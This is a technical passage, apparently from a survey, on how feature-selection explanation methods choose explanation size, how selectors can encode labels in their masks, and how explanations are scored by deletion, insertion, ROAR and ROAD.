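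Suppose a feature always has a mask value of 0.4. The cutoff counts it as hidden, but the correlation between x_j and z_j is

0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.55,

so the predictor still gets a good deal of information from it. Under INVASE, by contrast, each draw shows a feature fully or not at all.

The cutoff does little harm if nearly all mask values end up close to 0 or 1. Users can check this by plotting the values, and can also test the subset directly by setting each mask value to 0 or 1 and measuring how much the predictions change.

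Features with only two values are a bigger problem. Let x_j be 0 or 1 and keep the mask value at 0.4. The mixture is then 0 if x_j and its replacement are both 0, 0.4 if only x_j is 1, 0.6 if only the replacement is 1, and 1 if both are. Each case gives a different number, so the predictor can recover x_j exactly. The same is true of a mask value of 0.01, which adds almost nothing to the penalty. A real network may not learn to distinguish such close values, but nothing in the objective prevents it. The features that determine the labels in Ellinson and colleagues' synthetic tests all have many possible values, so those tests wouldn't reveal this problem.

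### Do conditional draws rule out encoding?

Ellinson and colleagues claim that information leakage, their term for encoding, would be impossible in an idealized version of Hide&Seek with a binary mask and conditional draws. Their argument is short. Let Z be the filled-in instance, made up of the visible values X_S and replacements for the rest. If the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden features given X_S, then

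p(Z) = p(X_S) p(hidden features | X_S) = p(X).

A filled-in instance then looks just like a real one, so the predictor can't detect which features were hidden or use that pattern as a code.

The equation is correct for a subset S chosen in advance, but a selector chooses S based on the whole instance, which changes the result. Let x1 be positive or negative with equal probability, let y be 1 if x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose the selector shows x1 only when it is positive. If x1 is negative, the explanation shows nothing, so a conditional draw is a random value of x1, which is positive half the time.

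The predictor is right 75 percent of the time if it guesses y = 1 for every positive value it receives and y = 0 for every negative one. The accuracy alone doesn't prove that the selector is encoding, because a selector that shows x1 on a coin flip also reaches 75 percent. Both show half a feature on average. The difference is in what the predictor can learn from the value it receives, z1:

| | x1 shown on a coin flip | x1 shown only when positive |
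|---|---|---|
| Share of z1 that is positive | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of y = 1 if z1 is positive | 75% | 67% |
| Chance of y = 1 if z1 is negative | 25% | 0% |
| Expected log-likelihood | −0.562 | −0.477 |

In the right-hand column, a negative z1 is always a replacement, because the selector never shows a negative value. The explanation is empty in these cases, yet the predictor can assign probability 1 to y = 0. The filled-in data also no longer has the same distribution as the real data, contrary to the equation.

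This example disproves the claim that leakage is impossible, but training wouldn't favor this selector. Its total loss, including the penalty, is 0.477 + 0.5λ. Always showing x1 gives a loss of λ and never showing it gives 0.693, and at every λ at least one of these is lower than the selector's loss.

A slightly larger example shows that training can favor encoding. Let y depend on five independent features, each equally likely to be positive or negative, so that y = 1 if an even number of them are negative. Any four of them reveal nothing about y. Add an irrelevant sixth feature, and let the selector show only this one, and only when its sign matches the label (positive for 1, negative for 0). The sign that the predictor receives then matches the label 75 percent of the time. At λ = 0.13, the total losses are:

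| Shown | Prediction loss | Average size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five relevant features | 0 | 5 | 0.650 |
| nothing | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| the irrelevant feature, when its sign matches | 0.562 | 0.5 | 0.627 |

The code has the lowest loss, although the right explanation has a lower loss than an empty one. The filled-in data has the same distribution as the real data, since the sixth feature is still positive half the time. Only that feature's relationship to the label has changed. So even p(Z) = p(X) isn't enough to rule out encoding. The example is contrived, and a real selector might never find this code, but a proof that encoding is impossible has to cover it.

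The guarantee holds only if the mask is binary, the conditional draws are exact, and the choice of S does not depend on the hidden values given the visible ones. This last condition already excludes encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, no matter what replaces the hidden features, so the guarantee assumes most of what it is meant to prove.

Ellinson and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with knockoffs, synthetic features that can replace any fixed subset of the real ones without changing the joint distribution. They recognize that a similar difficulty arises here, because this property fails when the selector chooses the subset from the data. Knockoffs gave no better selections than marginal draws and were clearly worse on Syn6, where the true positive rate fell from 98 to 89 percent.

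The actual method uses marginal draws. When the data is correlated, these offer another way to detect hidden features. If the two blood pressure readings differ by more than 1.5, one of them is very probably a replacement. Even so, Hide&Seek kept showing the switch feature on Syn4 to Syn6 at every correlation Ellinson and colleagues tried, up to 0.9.

The likely reason is that a code causes more prediction errors with random fillers. Hiding the switch doesn't hurt the predictor when the filler is zero, but a random replacement for a negative switch is positive half the time, which leads the predictor to the wrong formula. Showing one fewer feature is seldom worth these mistakes. This is a good practical argument for random fillers, but it depends on the data and on λ.

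### The filler changes the size of the explanation

If a filler pushes a model toward its original prediction, the model needs fewer visible features to keep that prediction. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, measured this effect on image classifiers. For each of 150 ImageNet photographs, they searched for a small set of pixels that keeps the predicted class, with at least 90 percent of the original confidence, when the rest of the image is hidden. They repeated the search with different fillers. The table gives the average share of the image left visible in the sets found by the search tool ReX.

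| Hidden pixels | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 11.0% | 17.4% | 6.3% |
| average value | 13.0% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| minimum value | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| maximum value | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| no filler (activations switched off) | 23.8% | 26.7% | 15.9% |

For ResNet-50, changing the filler from zero to the maximum value doubles the size of the explanation, with the same images and confidence threshold. For EfficientNet-V2, it makes almost no difference. The effect also depends on the search method. When LIME ranked the pixels for RegNet, the average explanation size was 7.2 percent with zeros and 25.1 percent with the maximum value.

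Chanchal and colleagues propose the method in the last row, which leaves the image unchanged and sets the network's activations from hidden regions to zero. This avoids choosing a filler, but it requires access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks. The separation isn't perfect, because some activations along the edge of a region combine visible and hidden pixels.

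Its explanations are the largest in the table, but smaller ones aren't necessarily better. In one example, EfficientNet-V2 still classified a masked photograph as an ibex with each of four fillers, although the visible pixels included no part of the animal. When the activations were switched off instead, the explanation included part of the ibex. When Chanchal and colleagues placed explanations on plain backgrounds of other colors, those found by switching off activations usually kept their class more often.

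The filler has a similar effect on trained selectors. On the paired images, Senetaire and colleagues trained the same LEX model with values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and found that the same λ produced explanations of very different sizes under different fillers. A λ tuned with zeros as the filler therefore can't be reused with random draws, and a difference in size between two methods may come from their fillers rather than their selectors.

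## Deciding how many features each input needs

With a sparsity penalty, the user controls only the average explanation size, and there is no check that the features shown for a particular patient or image are enough. Other methods apply a rule to each instance, usually adding features until some condition holds.

The simplest rule uses only the features' scores. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) keeps the fewest top features whose absolute scores add up to at least a set share of the total. In the three-bit example with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the Shapley values are 0.3 for a, −0.1 for b and 0.2 for c. With a share of 80 percent, the rule keeps a and c, which account for 0.5 of the total 0.6. This is the right explanation, but a share of 50 percent would keep only a, and a share of 90 percent would keep all three bits. The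 rule doesn't involve running the model on the features it keeps, so it provides no way to check which share is right.

### Revealing features step by step

In L2X, INVASE and REAL-X, the selector reads the whole instance before it chooses, which is what makes encoding possible. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector that sees only the features it has already selected. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), works as follows:

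1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Compute a stop probability from the visible values alone, and stop with that probability.
3. Otherwise, draw one or more new features from a distribution that also depends only on the visible values, and show them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process stops or reaches a limit of T steps. The predictor then forecasts the label from the visible features.

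In the three-bit example, SUWR can show c first, then a if c is 1 or b if c is 0, and then stop. This gives the right explanation for every instance. Features stay visible once shown. If SUWR could hide c again, the final mask would show only a, and the choice of a would reveal that c = 1.

Oosterhuis and colleagues want to rule out both label leakage, which is nearly the same as encoding, and feature leakage. There is no label leakage if p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) = p(y | x_S), where E_S = 1 again means that the selector chose the subset S, and no feature leakage if

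p(hidden features | x_S, E_S = 1) = p(hidden features | x_S).

They prove that both equations hold exactly when the probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S. Two patients with the same values in S must therefore have the same chance of getting S as their explanation. SUWR meets this condition because every decision it makes in selecting S uses only values that end up in S. So joint training is safe in principle, because the mask contains no code for the predictor to learn.

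The selector must draw the first feature from the same distribution for every instance, because it has no feature values to condition on yet. The same is true of any leak-free method that shows exactly one feature, if all combinations of values are possible. With two features, for example, the probability of showing only x1 can depend only on x1, and the probability of showing only x2 can depend only on x2. Changing x1 can't affect the second probability, and therefore can't affect the first, because the two add up to 1. The same argument applies to x2, so both probabilities are constant.

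Ruling out feature leakage can make explanations longer. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when at least one of ten independent tests is positive. For a patient with one positive test, that result alone establishes the illness. But a selector can find it only by looking at the other tests, so its choice reveals something about them. This is feature leakage without label leakage, because the visible result already determines the label. To avoid this leakage, SUWR has to reveal tests until it reaches the positive one, which takes 5.5 tests on average, and all of them stay in the explanation. The example is an exception to the claim by Oosterhuis and colleagues that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated.

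They also conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector if all combinations of feature values are possible, but one step of the proof is missing. If some combinations are impossible, SUWR can't reproduce every leak-free selector. For example, suppose each patient tests positive on exactly one of three tests. A selector can show only the positive test without leakage, because that result implies the other two are negative. SUWR can't do this, because it may have to show a negative test first.

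### What the steps cost and how well they work

SUWR still needs a sparsity penalty for training. It draws a full sequence of T steps and computes the loss after each one, including λ times the number of visible features. It weights each loss by the probability of stopping at exactly that step, which is the stop probability there times the probability of not having stopped earlier. The same λ applies to every input, but the number of features can vary because the decision to stop depends on the values revealed so far.

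Each step takes another pass through the selector, whereas L2X needs only one. Revealing 50 pixels one at a time takes 50 passes. Oosterhuis and colleagues reduced the number of passes on images of clothing by revealing patches of nine pixels, and they suggest using a small, fast selector.

Their first experiment tests for leakage directly. Each instance is ten random bits in five pairs, and its label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. If one bit of a pair is 0, the other doesn't affect the label, so good explanations differ between instances. Because there are only 1,024 possible instances, linear programming can closely approximate the best leak-free trade-off between error and size by assigning one probability to each of the 59,049 possible masked instances.

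L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network that selects features in several stages) all did better than this limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits. REAL-X's result is consistent with the three-bit example, where it encodes the switch if it can show only one bit. SUWR stayed within the limit.

The second experiment used Syn1 to Syn6, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test instances. The results for Syn4 are averages over five runs, in percent except for the AUROC:

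| Method | Switch shown | True positive rate | False discovery rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5 | 79.2 | 34.7 | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56 | 91 | 10.2 | 0.792 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 99.9 | 41.9 | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 0.810 |
| Only the relevant features | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.818 |

SUWR also had the highest AUROC of the four on Syn5 and Syn6. Oosterhuis and colleagues think that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit, which would explain why those methods beat the limit in the first experiment but do worse on new data here.

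The table gives less evidence about whether SUWR stops at the right time. On Syn4, the limit was five steps of one feature each, and a perfect ranking that always shows five features has a false discovery rate of 20 percent. SUWR's rate is the same, so it probably ran to the limit for nearly every instance, including those with only three relevant features. On Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6, λ was zero and the limit equaled the true number of relevant features, so SUWR could not show too many. Syn1 is better evidence for the stopping rule, because SUWR could show four features when only two were relevant, and its false discovery rate was 2.35 percent.

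On handwritten digits and clothing images, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X at the same explanation size. Oosterhuis and colleagues left out L2X and INVASE because both had earlier shown encoding on digits. The order of SUWR's steps can also be informative. In one image of a 3, the first three patches left only 3 and 8 as likely answers. The fourth patch was blank, which favored 3, and filling it with gray pixels changed the prediction to 8.

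### Image regions and a certainty level

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, argue that counting pixels is a poor way to measure the size of an image explanation. An evenly spaced grid of pixels can hide most of an image while leaving its content recognizable, so a mask can be sparse without explaining anything. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier given about 20 percent of each image's pixels, arranged in such a grid, was 94.6 percent accurate, compared with 95.8 percent for full images.

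Their method, P2P, selects regions instead. The standard SLIC algorithm first divides each image into about 100 superpixels, patches of neighboring pixels with similar colors. The selector computes values for every pixel and averages them within each region. These averages define a joint normal distribution over the regions' log-odds of being shown, so the model can learn that certain regions belong together. P2P then draws a binary mask with the Gumbel-softmax trick and sets hidden regions to zero.

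Let τ be the largest share of the image that the mask may show, and p̄ the expected share that it does show. Training minimizes

−log p(y | masked x) − λ₁ log(1 − p̄) if p̄ > τ,

and only the first term if p̄ ≤ τ, plus a small penalty on the correlations between regions. The size penalty disappears once the mask is within the limit, so λ₁ needs little tuning. During training, P2P draws τ at random between 0.05 and 1 for each image and gives it to the selector as an input. One selector can then produce masks of any size.

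For a new image, P2P raises τ in steps and stops at

τ* = the smallest τ for which max_c p(c | masked x) ≥ δ,

where c runs over the classes and δ is a certainty level set by the user. The rule accepts certainty about any class. Vandenhirtz and Vogt deliberately avoid fixing the class in advance, for example from the full image, because the prediction would then no longer rest on the visible regions alone.

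P2P was compared with REAL-X and four other methods. RB-AEM extends REAL-X with a geometric constraint, so that it doesn't select each pixel independently. COMET learns to dim the pixels that a pretrained classifier doesn't need, using fractional mask values. DiET searches for a mask under which a more robust copy of a model gives the same predictions as the original. In B-cos networks, the weights are constrained to align with relevant patterns in the input.

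The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet with 1,000 classes, ImageNet-9 with nine broad classes, and COCO-10, a set of everyday photographs with 1,000 training and 100 test images per class. Overlap is the share of visible pixels that lie on the labeled object. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | COCO-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-9 accuracy | COCO-10 overlap | ImageNet-9 overlap |
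|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 95.8 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 94.5 | – | – |
| P2P | 94.5 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 94.4 | 47.0 | 69.3 |
| COMET | 94.4 | 88.4 | 70.9 | 94.1 | 36.4 | 63.7 |
| B-cos | 93.8 | 84.5 | 58.3 | 92.2 | 34.6 | 53.3 |
| REAL-X | 90.4 | 84.0 | 69.1 | 89.3 | 33.3 | 56.1 |
| RB-AEM | 78.0 | 73.0 | 57.8 | 81.7 | 24.6 | 32.5 |
| DiET | 56.0 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 30.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Random selection | – | – | – | – | 25.5 | 38.5 |

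P2P has the best overlap on both datasets where overlap was measured, and nearly matches the accuracy of a full-image classifier on three of the four datasets. On ImageNet, it is less accurate than COMET and REAL-X. P2P showed about 24 percent of each image on CIFAR-10, 42 percent on COCO-10, 48 percent on ImageNet and 30 percent on ImageNet-9. Vandenhirtz and Vogt set the other methods to similar average sizes, so only P2P could show more of an image in harder cases. When they gave P2P a fixed size, its accuracy fell.

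COMET's accuracy is hard to attribute to its explanations. Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks, so that the classifier received the supposedly unimportant pixels at full strength and the important ones dimmed. Accuracy on COCO-10 fell only from 88.4 to 88.0 percent. The classifier can evidently still use the dimmed pixels, which is a risk with any fractional mask.

A photograph's background can also help identify its class, so low overlap isn't always an error. Another test removed this ambiguity by pasting objects onto unrelated scenes. In that test, P2P had 83.0 percent overlap, COMET had 82.9 percent, and REAL-X had 71.2 percent.

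The certainty level, δ, controls how much of the input stays visible. On COCO-10, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.8 halves the visible share, from 42 to 21 percent, and lowers accuracy from 89.5 to 82.9 percent. But δ isn't the probability that a prediction is right, since more than one in ten predictions on COCO-10 is still wrong at 0.99.

A more serious problem with using certainty as a stopping rule is that P2P's selector and predictor could learn to encode the prediction in the choice of regions, since the selector reads the whole image and the two train together. The predictor would then become certain after very few regions, and the rule would accept those regions as a short explanation. The overlap results suggest that P2P mostly shows relevant regions, but they can't rule out that the choice among them also carries information.

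### One network that predicts and explains

A different approach is to train the model itself to produce an explanation. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call this sufficient subset training (SST). One network outputs both a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with numbers of at least 0.5 form the explanation. The masked instance then goes through the same network again. The training loss is

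prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss.

The faithfulness loss is low when the masked instance gets the same predicted class as the full instance. The size loss is the sum of the feature numbers. λ weights faithfulness, and ξ acts as the sparsity penalty.

A subset counts as sufficient if it preserves the predicted class, which is a weaker requirement than preserving p(y | x). Bassan and colleagues distinguish three versions:

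- **Baseline sufficiency:** the class stays the same when the hidden features take fixed values, such as zero.
- **Probabilistic sufficiency:** the class stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the hidden features take random values.
- **Robust sufficiency:** the class stays the same for all hidden values within a set distance of the original ones.

The versions can give different results. One example is a model that outputs a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, applied to an instance in which all three bits are 1. Under robust sufficiency, the hidden bits can take any value.

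| Shown | Class kept with zeros | Chance with random bits | Class kept for all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | 75% | no |
| b | yes | 75% | no |
| a and c | yes | 100% | yes |

When hidden features are set to zero, b alone is sufficient, even though b has no effect on the output when c is 1. This happens because hiding c sets the switch to 0, which makes the output depend on b. With random values, b alone is not sufficient if the user requires a probability above 75 percent, and under robust sufficiency it never is.

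For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is computationally hard in all three versions. The baseline version is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Approximating the smallest size is also hard in general. In the robust version, even checking a single subset is difficult, because it requires proving that no allowed change to the hidden features alters the class.

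The smallest explanation is much easier to find for linear models. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) proves that for a linear classifier, adding features in order of their contribution until the class is certain gives the smallest robust explanation. This works because the contributions add up, so taking the largest first reaches the threshold with the fewest features. In a neural network, one feature's contribution can depend on all the others.

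SST learns to produce small subsets that are usually sufficient, instead of solving the hard problem exactly. Bassan and colleagues measured how often the subsets were sufficient. IMDB contains movie reviews, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model must identify. The last column is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Data | Sufficiency | Size | Class kept | Accuracy change |
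|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | baseline | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| MNIST | probabilistic | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.4 |
| MNIST | robust | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 13.0% | 90.4% | −2.0 |
| ImageNet | robust | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB | baseline | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.9 |
| IMDB | probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.9 |
| SNLI | baseline | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.3 |
| SNLI | probabilistic | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.6 |

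The tiny explanations on MNIST identify pixels that the model is sensitive to, rather than pixels that are enough to recognize the digit. A size of 0.65 percent is about five pixels, too few to show the shape of a digit. The robust test lets each hidden pixel change by at most 0.12, on what is normally a scale from 0 to 1, so the digit remains visible in the hidden pixels. Bassan and colleagues note that their random values for MNIST also stay within a limited range. When they set the hidden pixels to zero instead, the robust explanations kept the class in only 11.8 percent of cases and the probabilistic ones in 8.2 percent, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

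The size still depends on a global penalty. Bassan and colleagues chose ξ by trying several values and found that a very small ξ left about half of the features visible. This is probably because about half of the feature numbers are above 0.5 when training starts.

The main advantage of SST is speed after training, because it produces an explanation with every prediction. On ImageNet, the search methods Anchors and SIS averaged about 119 and 262 seconds per image. But training SST with robust masks took about 80 hours, versus 21 for an ordinary model. SST's explanations are also not always better. On IMDB with baseline masking, SIS kept the class in 97.9 percent of reviews using 22.6 percent of the words, while SST used 29 percent to reach almost the same rate, though SIS took about 15 seconds per review.

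### Calibrating the size to an error rate

In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) leave the model and the explanation method unchanged and only choose where to cut off the list of scores. They apply conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to give a guarantee about new cases. The user sets an error rate ε, such as 5 percent, and supplies a calibration set of images that the model didn't train on.

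For each calibration image, the method finds the highest score threshold at which the pixels that reach it are enough to keep the predicted class. It sets all other pixels to the average value from the training data. The method then picks a common threshold low enough that about 95 percent of the calibration images have their own threshold at or above it. For a new image, it shows every pixel whose score reaches the common threshold, so the number of pixels shown varies from image to image.

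A second version shows a superpixel if enough of its pixels pass the threshold. A third also rescales each image's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, which makes a common threshold more comparable across images.

The theorem assumes that the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, the probability of leaving out a feature that is important for keeping the predicted class is at most ε. This probability is an average over images, so the error rate can be much higher for one kind of image than for another. The guarantee applies only to the chosen filler, and it covers agreement with the model, not whether the model is right.

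Another limitation is that the guarantee covers only whether the explanation includes a sufficient subset of pixels, meaning one that keeps the class by itself. It ensures that all the displayed pixels together keep the class only if adding pixels to a sufficient subset never changes the class. Suppose an image keeps its class with the top 10 percent of pixels, loses it with the top 20 percent and regains it with the top 60 percent. Calibration records the threshold for 10 percent. If the common threshold shows 20 percent, the explanation contains the sufficient subset, but the class has changed.

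The experiments suggest that this matters. The table gives results for Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The scores come from FastSHAP, a network that estimates Shapley values in one pass, and are rescaled in the superpixel columns.

| Confidence level (1 − ε) | Superpixels: size | Superpixels: class kept | Pixels: size | Pixels: class kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 91.0% | 11% | 77.7% |
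| 90% | 25% | 93.4% | 16% | 80.7% |
| 95% | 34% | 96.5% | 37% | 84.8% |
| 99% | 45% | 98.9% | 80% | 96.4% |

With single pixels, the predicted class stays the same less often than the confidence level requires, at every setting. At the 95 percent level, the shortfall is ten percentage points, too large to be chance. Superpixels do better, but on photographs of flowers and pets the class stayed the same only about 91 percent of the time at that level.

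Calibration also can't keep explanations small when the scores rank features poorly. At 95 percent confidence, Kernel SHAP's explanations covered more than 90 percent of the image on all six datasets, because its scores didn't separate the important regions well enough. Even FastSHAP needed 90 percent of each flower image. A large explanation at least suggests that the scores are of little use for that dataset.

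### Leaving the choice until the end

*MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) does not fix the explanation's size in advance. It divides an image into about 100 segments and uses an evolutionary search to find sets of segments that show little of the image but preserve the model's confidence. It returns a Pareto front, a collection of explanations in which none is both smaller and more faithful than another. The search runs the model 2,500 times for each image.

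For one image of a skin cancer, the model's confidence was 0.99 with the whole image visible. It was 0.02 with 15 percent of the segments visible, 0.20 with 22 percent and 0.69 with 36 percent. With only LIME's five segments visible, it was almost zero. The larger explanations added surrounding skin and parts of the image border, and dropped some segments that the smaller ones had used. Comparing them could show a doctor that the prediction depends on more than the lesion itself, which no single explanation would have revealed.

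Chowdhury and Dubey report that MOXIE's fronts scored higher than LIME's explanations on all 100 test images, 50 of skin lesions and 50 of blood cells. The score measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs an explanation or front covers, so it favors methods that return many explanations. On the blood cells, MOXIE found an explanation that was at least as good on both objectives, and better on one, for only 27 to 39 percent of LIME's results.

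The skin images also show a weakness of sizing explanations by sufficiency. The model assigned 38 of the 50 to one common class, and it remained almost fully confident in that class when only about 1 percent of the image was visible. If a nearly blank image already gets the same prediction, almost any explanation is sufficient, and a small size doesn't prove that the visible part matters.

### What the user has to choose

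All of these methods require the user to choose a setting, but they differ in which setting it is and what it controls for a single instance.

| Method | User's choice | Effect on one instance |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | number of features, k | fixes the size exactly |
| INVASE, REAL-X, Hide&Seek | sparsity penalty, λ | no direct control |
| Share of scores | share of the total score | sets how far down the ranking to go |
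| SUWR | λ and a step limit, T | caps the size; a learned rule decides when to stop |
| P2P | certainty level, δ | adds regions until the predictor is certain enough |
| SST | type of sufficiency and size penalty, ξ | no direct control |
| Conformal explainers | error rate, ε | sets a score threshold; the error rate holds only on average |
| MOXIE | one explanation from the front | fixes the size after the user has seen the alternatives |

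A certainty level or an error rate is easier to set than λ because it has a meaning outside the training formula. A certainty level suits someone who has to act on one prediction and wants to see what made the predictor confident. An error rate is more useful to an auditor who reviews thousands of predictions and can accept some failures if their frequency is known. But the auditor should measure that frequency on new data, since the predicted class can change more often than the chosen rate.

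## Fidelity scores based on deleting, keeping and retraining

Real data rarely comes with a known correct explanation, so researchers usually score explanations by changing the input and measuring how the model's output changes. They test whether the features in the explanation are enough for the prediction, and whether deleting those features weakens it.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with supporting passages marked by people, includes a score for each question. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text, and R the words in the explanation. Then

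sufficiency = s(full text) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without R).

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name, and a high comprehensiveness score. L2X's post-hoc accuracy also tests sufficiency, but only by checking whether the top label stays the same.

The two scores can rank explanations differently. For example, an invented model classifies the review "really superb, delightful". It gives the positive label a probability of 0.9 when "really" appears with one or both words of praise, 0.8 when one or both appear without "really", and 0.5 when "really" appears alone.

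| Explanation | Shown alone | After deleting it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| really | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency favors "superb". Comprehensiveness favors "really", because "delightful" makes up for the loss of "superb" and nothing makes up for the loss of "really".

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third score, infidelity. Infidelity applies to importance scores instead of subsets, and is the average squared error when those scores are used to predict how random changes to the input change the output. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of score depends on what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation. They studied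 the notices in which US lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit, and found that this setting justified some choices but did not settle others.

### A deletion curve

*RISE* (2018) proposed two scores that use a whole ranking of pixels instead of one subset. Deletion removes the pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class. A small area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from an image without content and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

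The numbers in this example are invented. A model gives a 0.90 probability that a photograph shows a goldfish, and the test deletes the image in five equal steps.

| Share deleted | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the explanation's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Each step covers a strip 0.2 wide, whose height is the average of its two ends. The area for the explanation is therefore

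0.2 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.32,

compared with 0.53 for the random order. A selector that outputs only a subset gives a single point on such a curve.

Deletion and insertion test the model on different kinds of images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real photograph and stays close to it for the first steps, while insertion starts from a black image. It also finds that deletion favors sharp importance maps and insertion favors spread-out ones. The paper recommends deletion, the score on which its own method does best.

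### ROAR retrains the model

The curve can fall because the deleted pixels were important or because the model was never trained on images with holes in them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of the unfamiliar input. When a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with a constant, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new classifier trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most images, and most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input.

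Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds this retraining into the test:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. The better the explanation method, the faster the accuracy should fall as the deleted share grows.

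Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. Accuracy probably fell because all 16 features shared some noise, which the original model used the uninformative features to cancel. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

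They then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. Three basic methods did no better than a random ranking:

- plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel;
- Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients while the image changes from black to its real values;
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients along the way.

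SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. But squaring the maps before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad) gave results far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of ROAR. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the explanations describe the original model. If the original model ignored a useful feature, a correct explanation ranks that feature low, and the retrained network can learn to use it. The score then reflects the data more than the original model.

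### ROAD and the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes left by deleted pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of missing pixels are an additional cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR deletes it and leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network reads the label from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score. This is the same problem as encoding, except that here the network used for scoring learns the code.

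Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x' the image after deletion and filling:

I(x' ; C) = I(x' ; C | M) + I(M ; C) − I(M ; C | x').

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known, and subtracting it can cancel the second. But with a constant filler, the mask can be recovered from the filled image, so the third term is zero and none of the second is cancelled.

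One experiment tested how much information real masks contain by training a network on masks alone, without pixel values. The masks came from variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation on CIFAR-10. For the most revealing method, the network identified the class with almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network that received the full images. None of these methods trains a selector, so ordinary importance maps can reveal the class too.

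An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes deleted pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, weighting the four direct neighbors by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each, and adds a little random noise. If the direct neighbors have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value before noise is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighboring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the averaging equations for all the missing pixels together.

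The filler strongly affected how the test ranked eight explanation methods. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Constant filler | ROAD's filler |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs. least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first vs. least important first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
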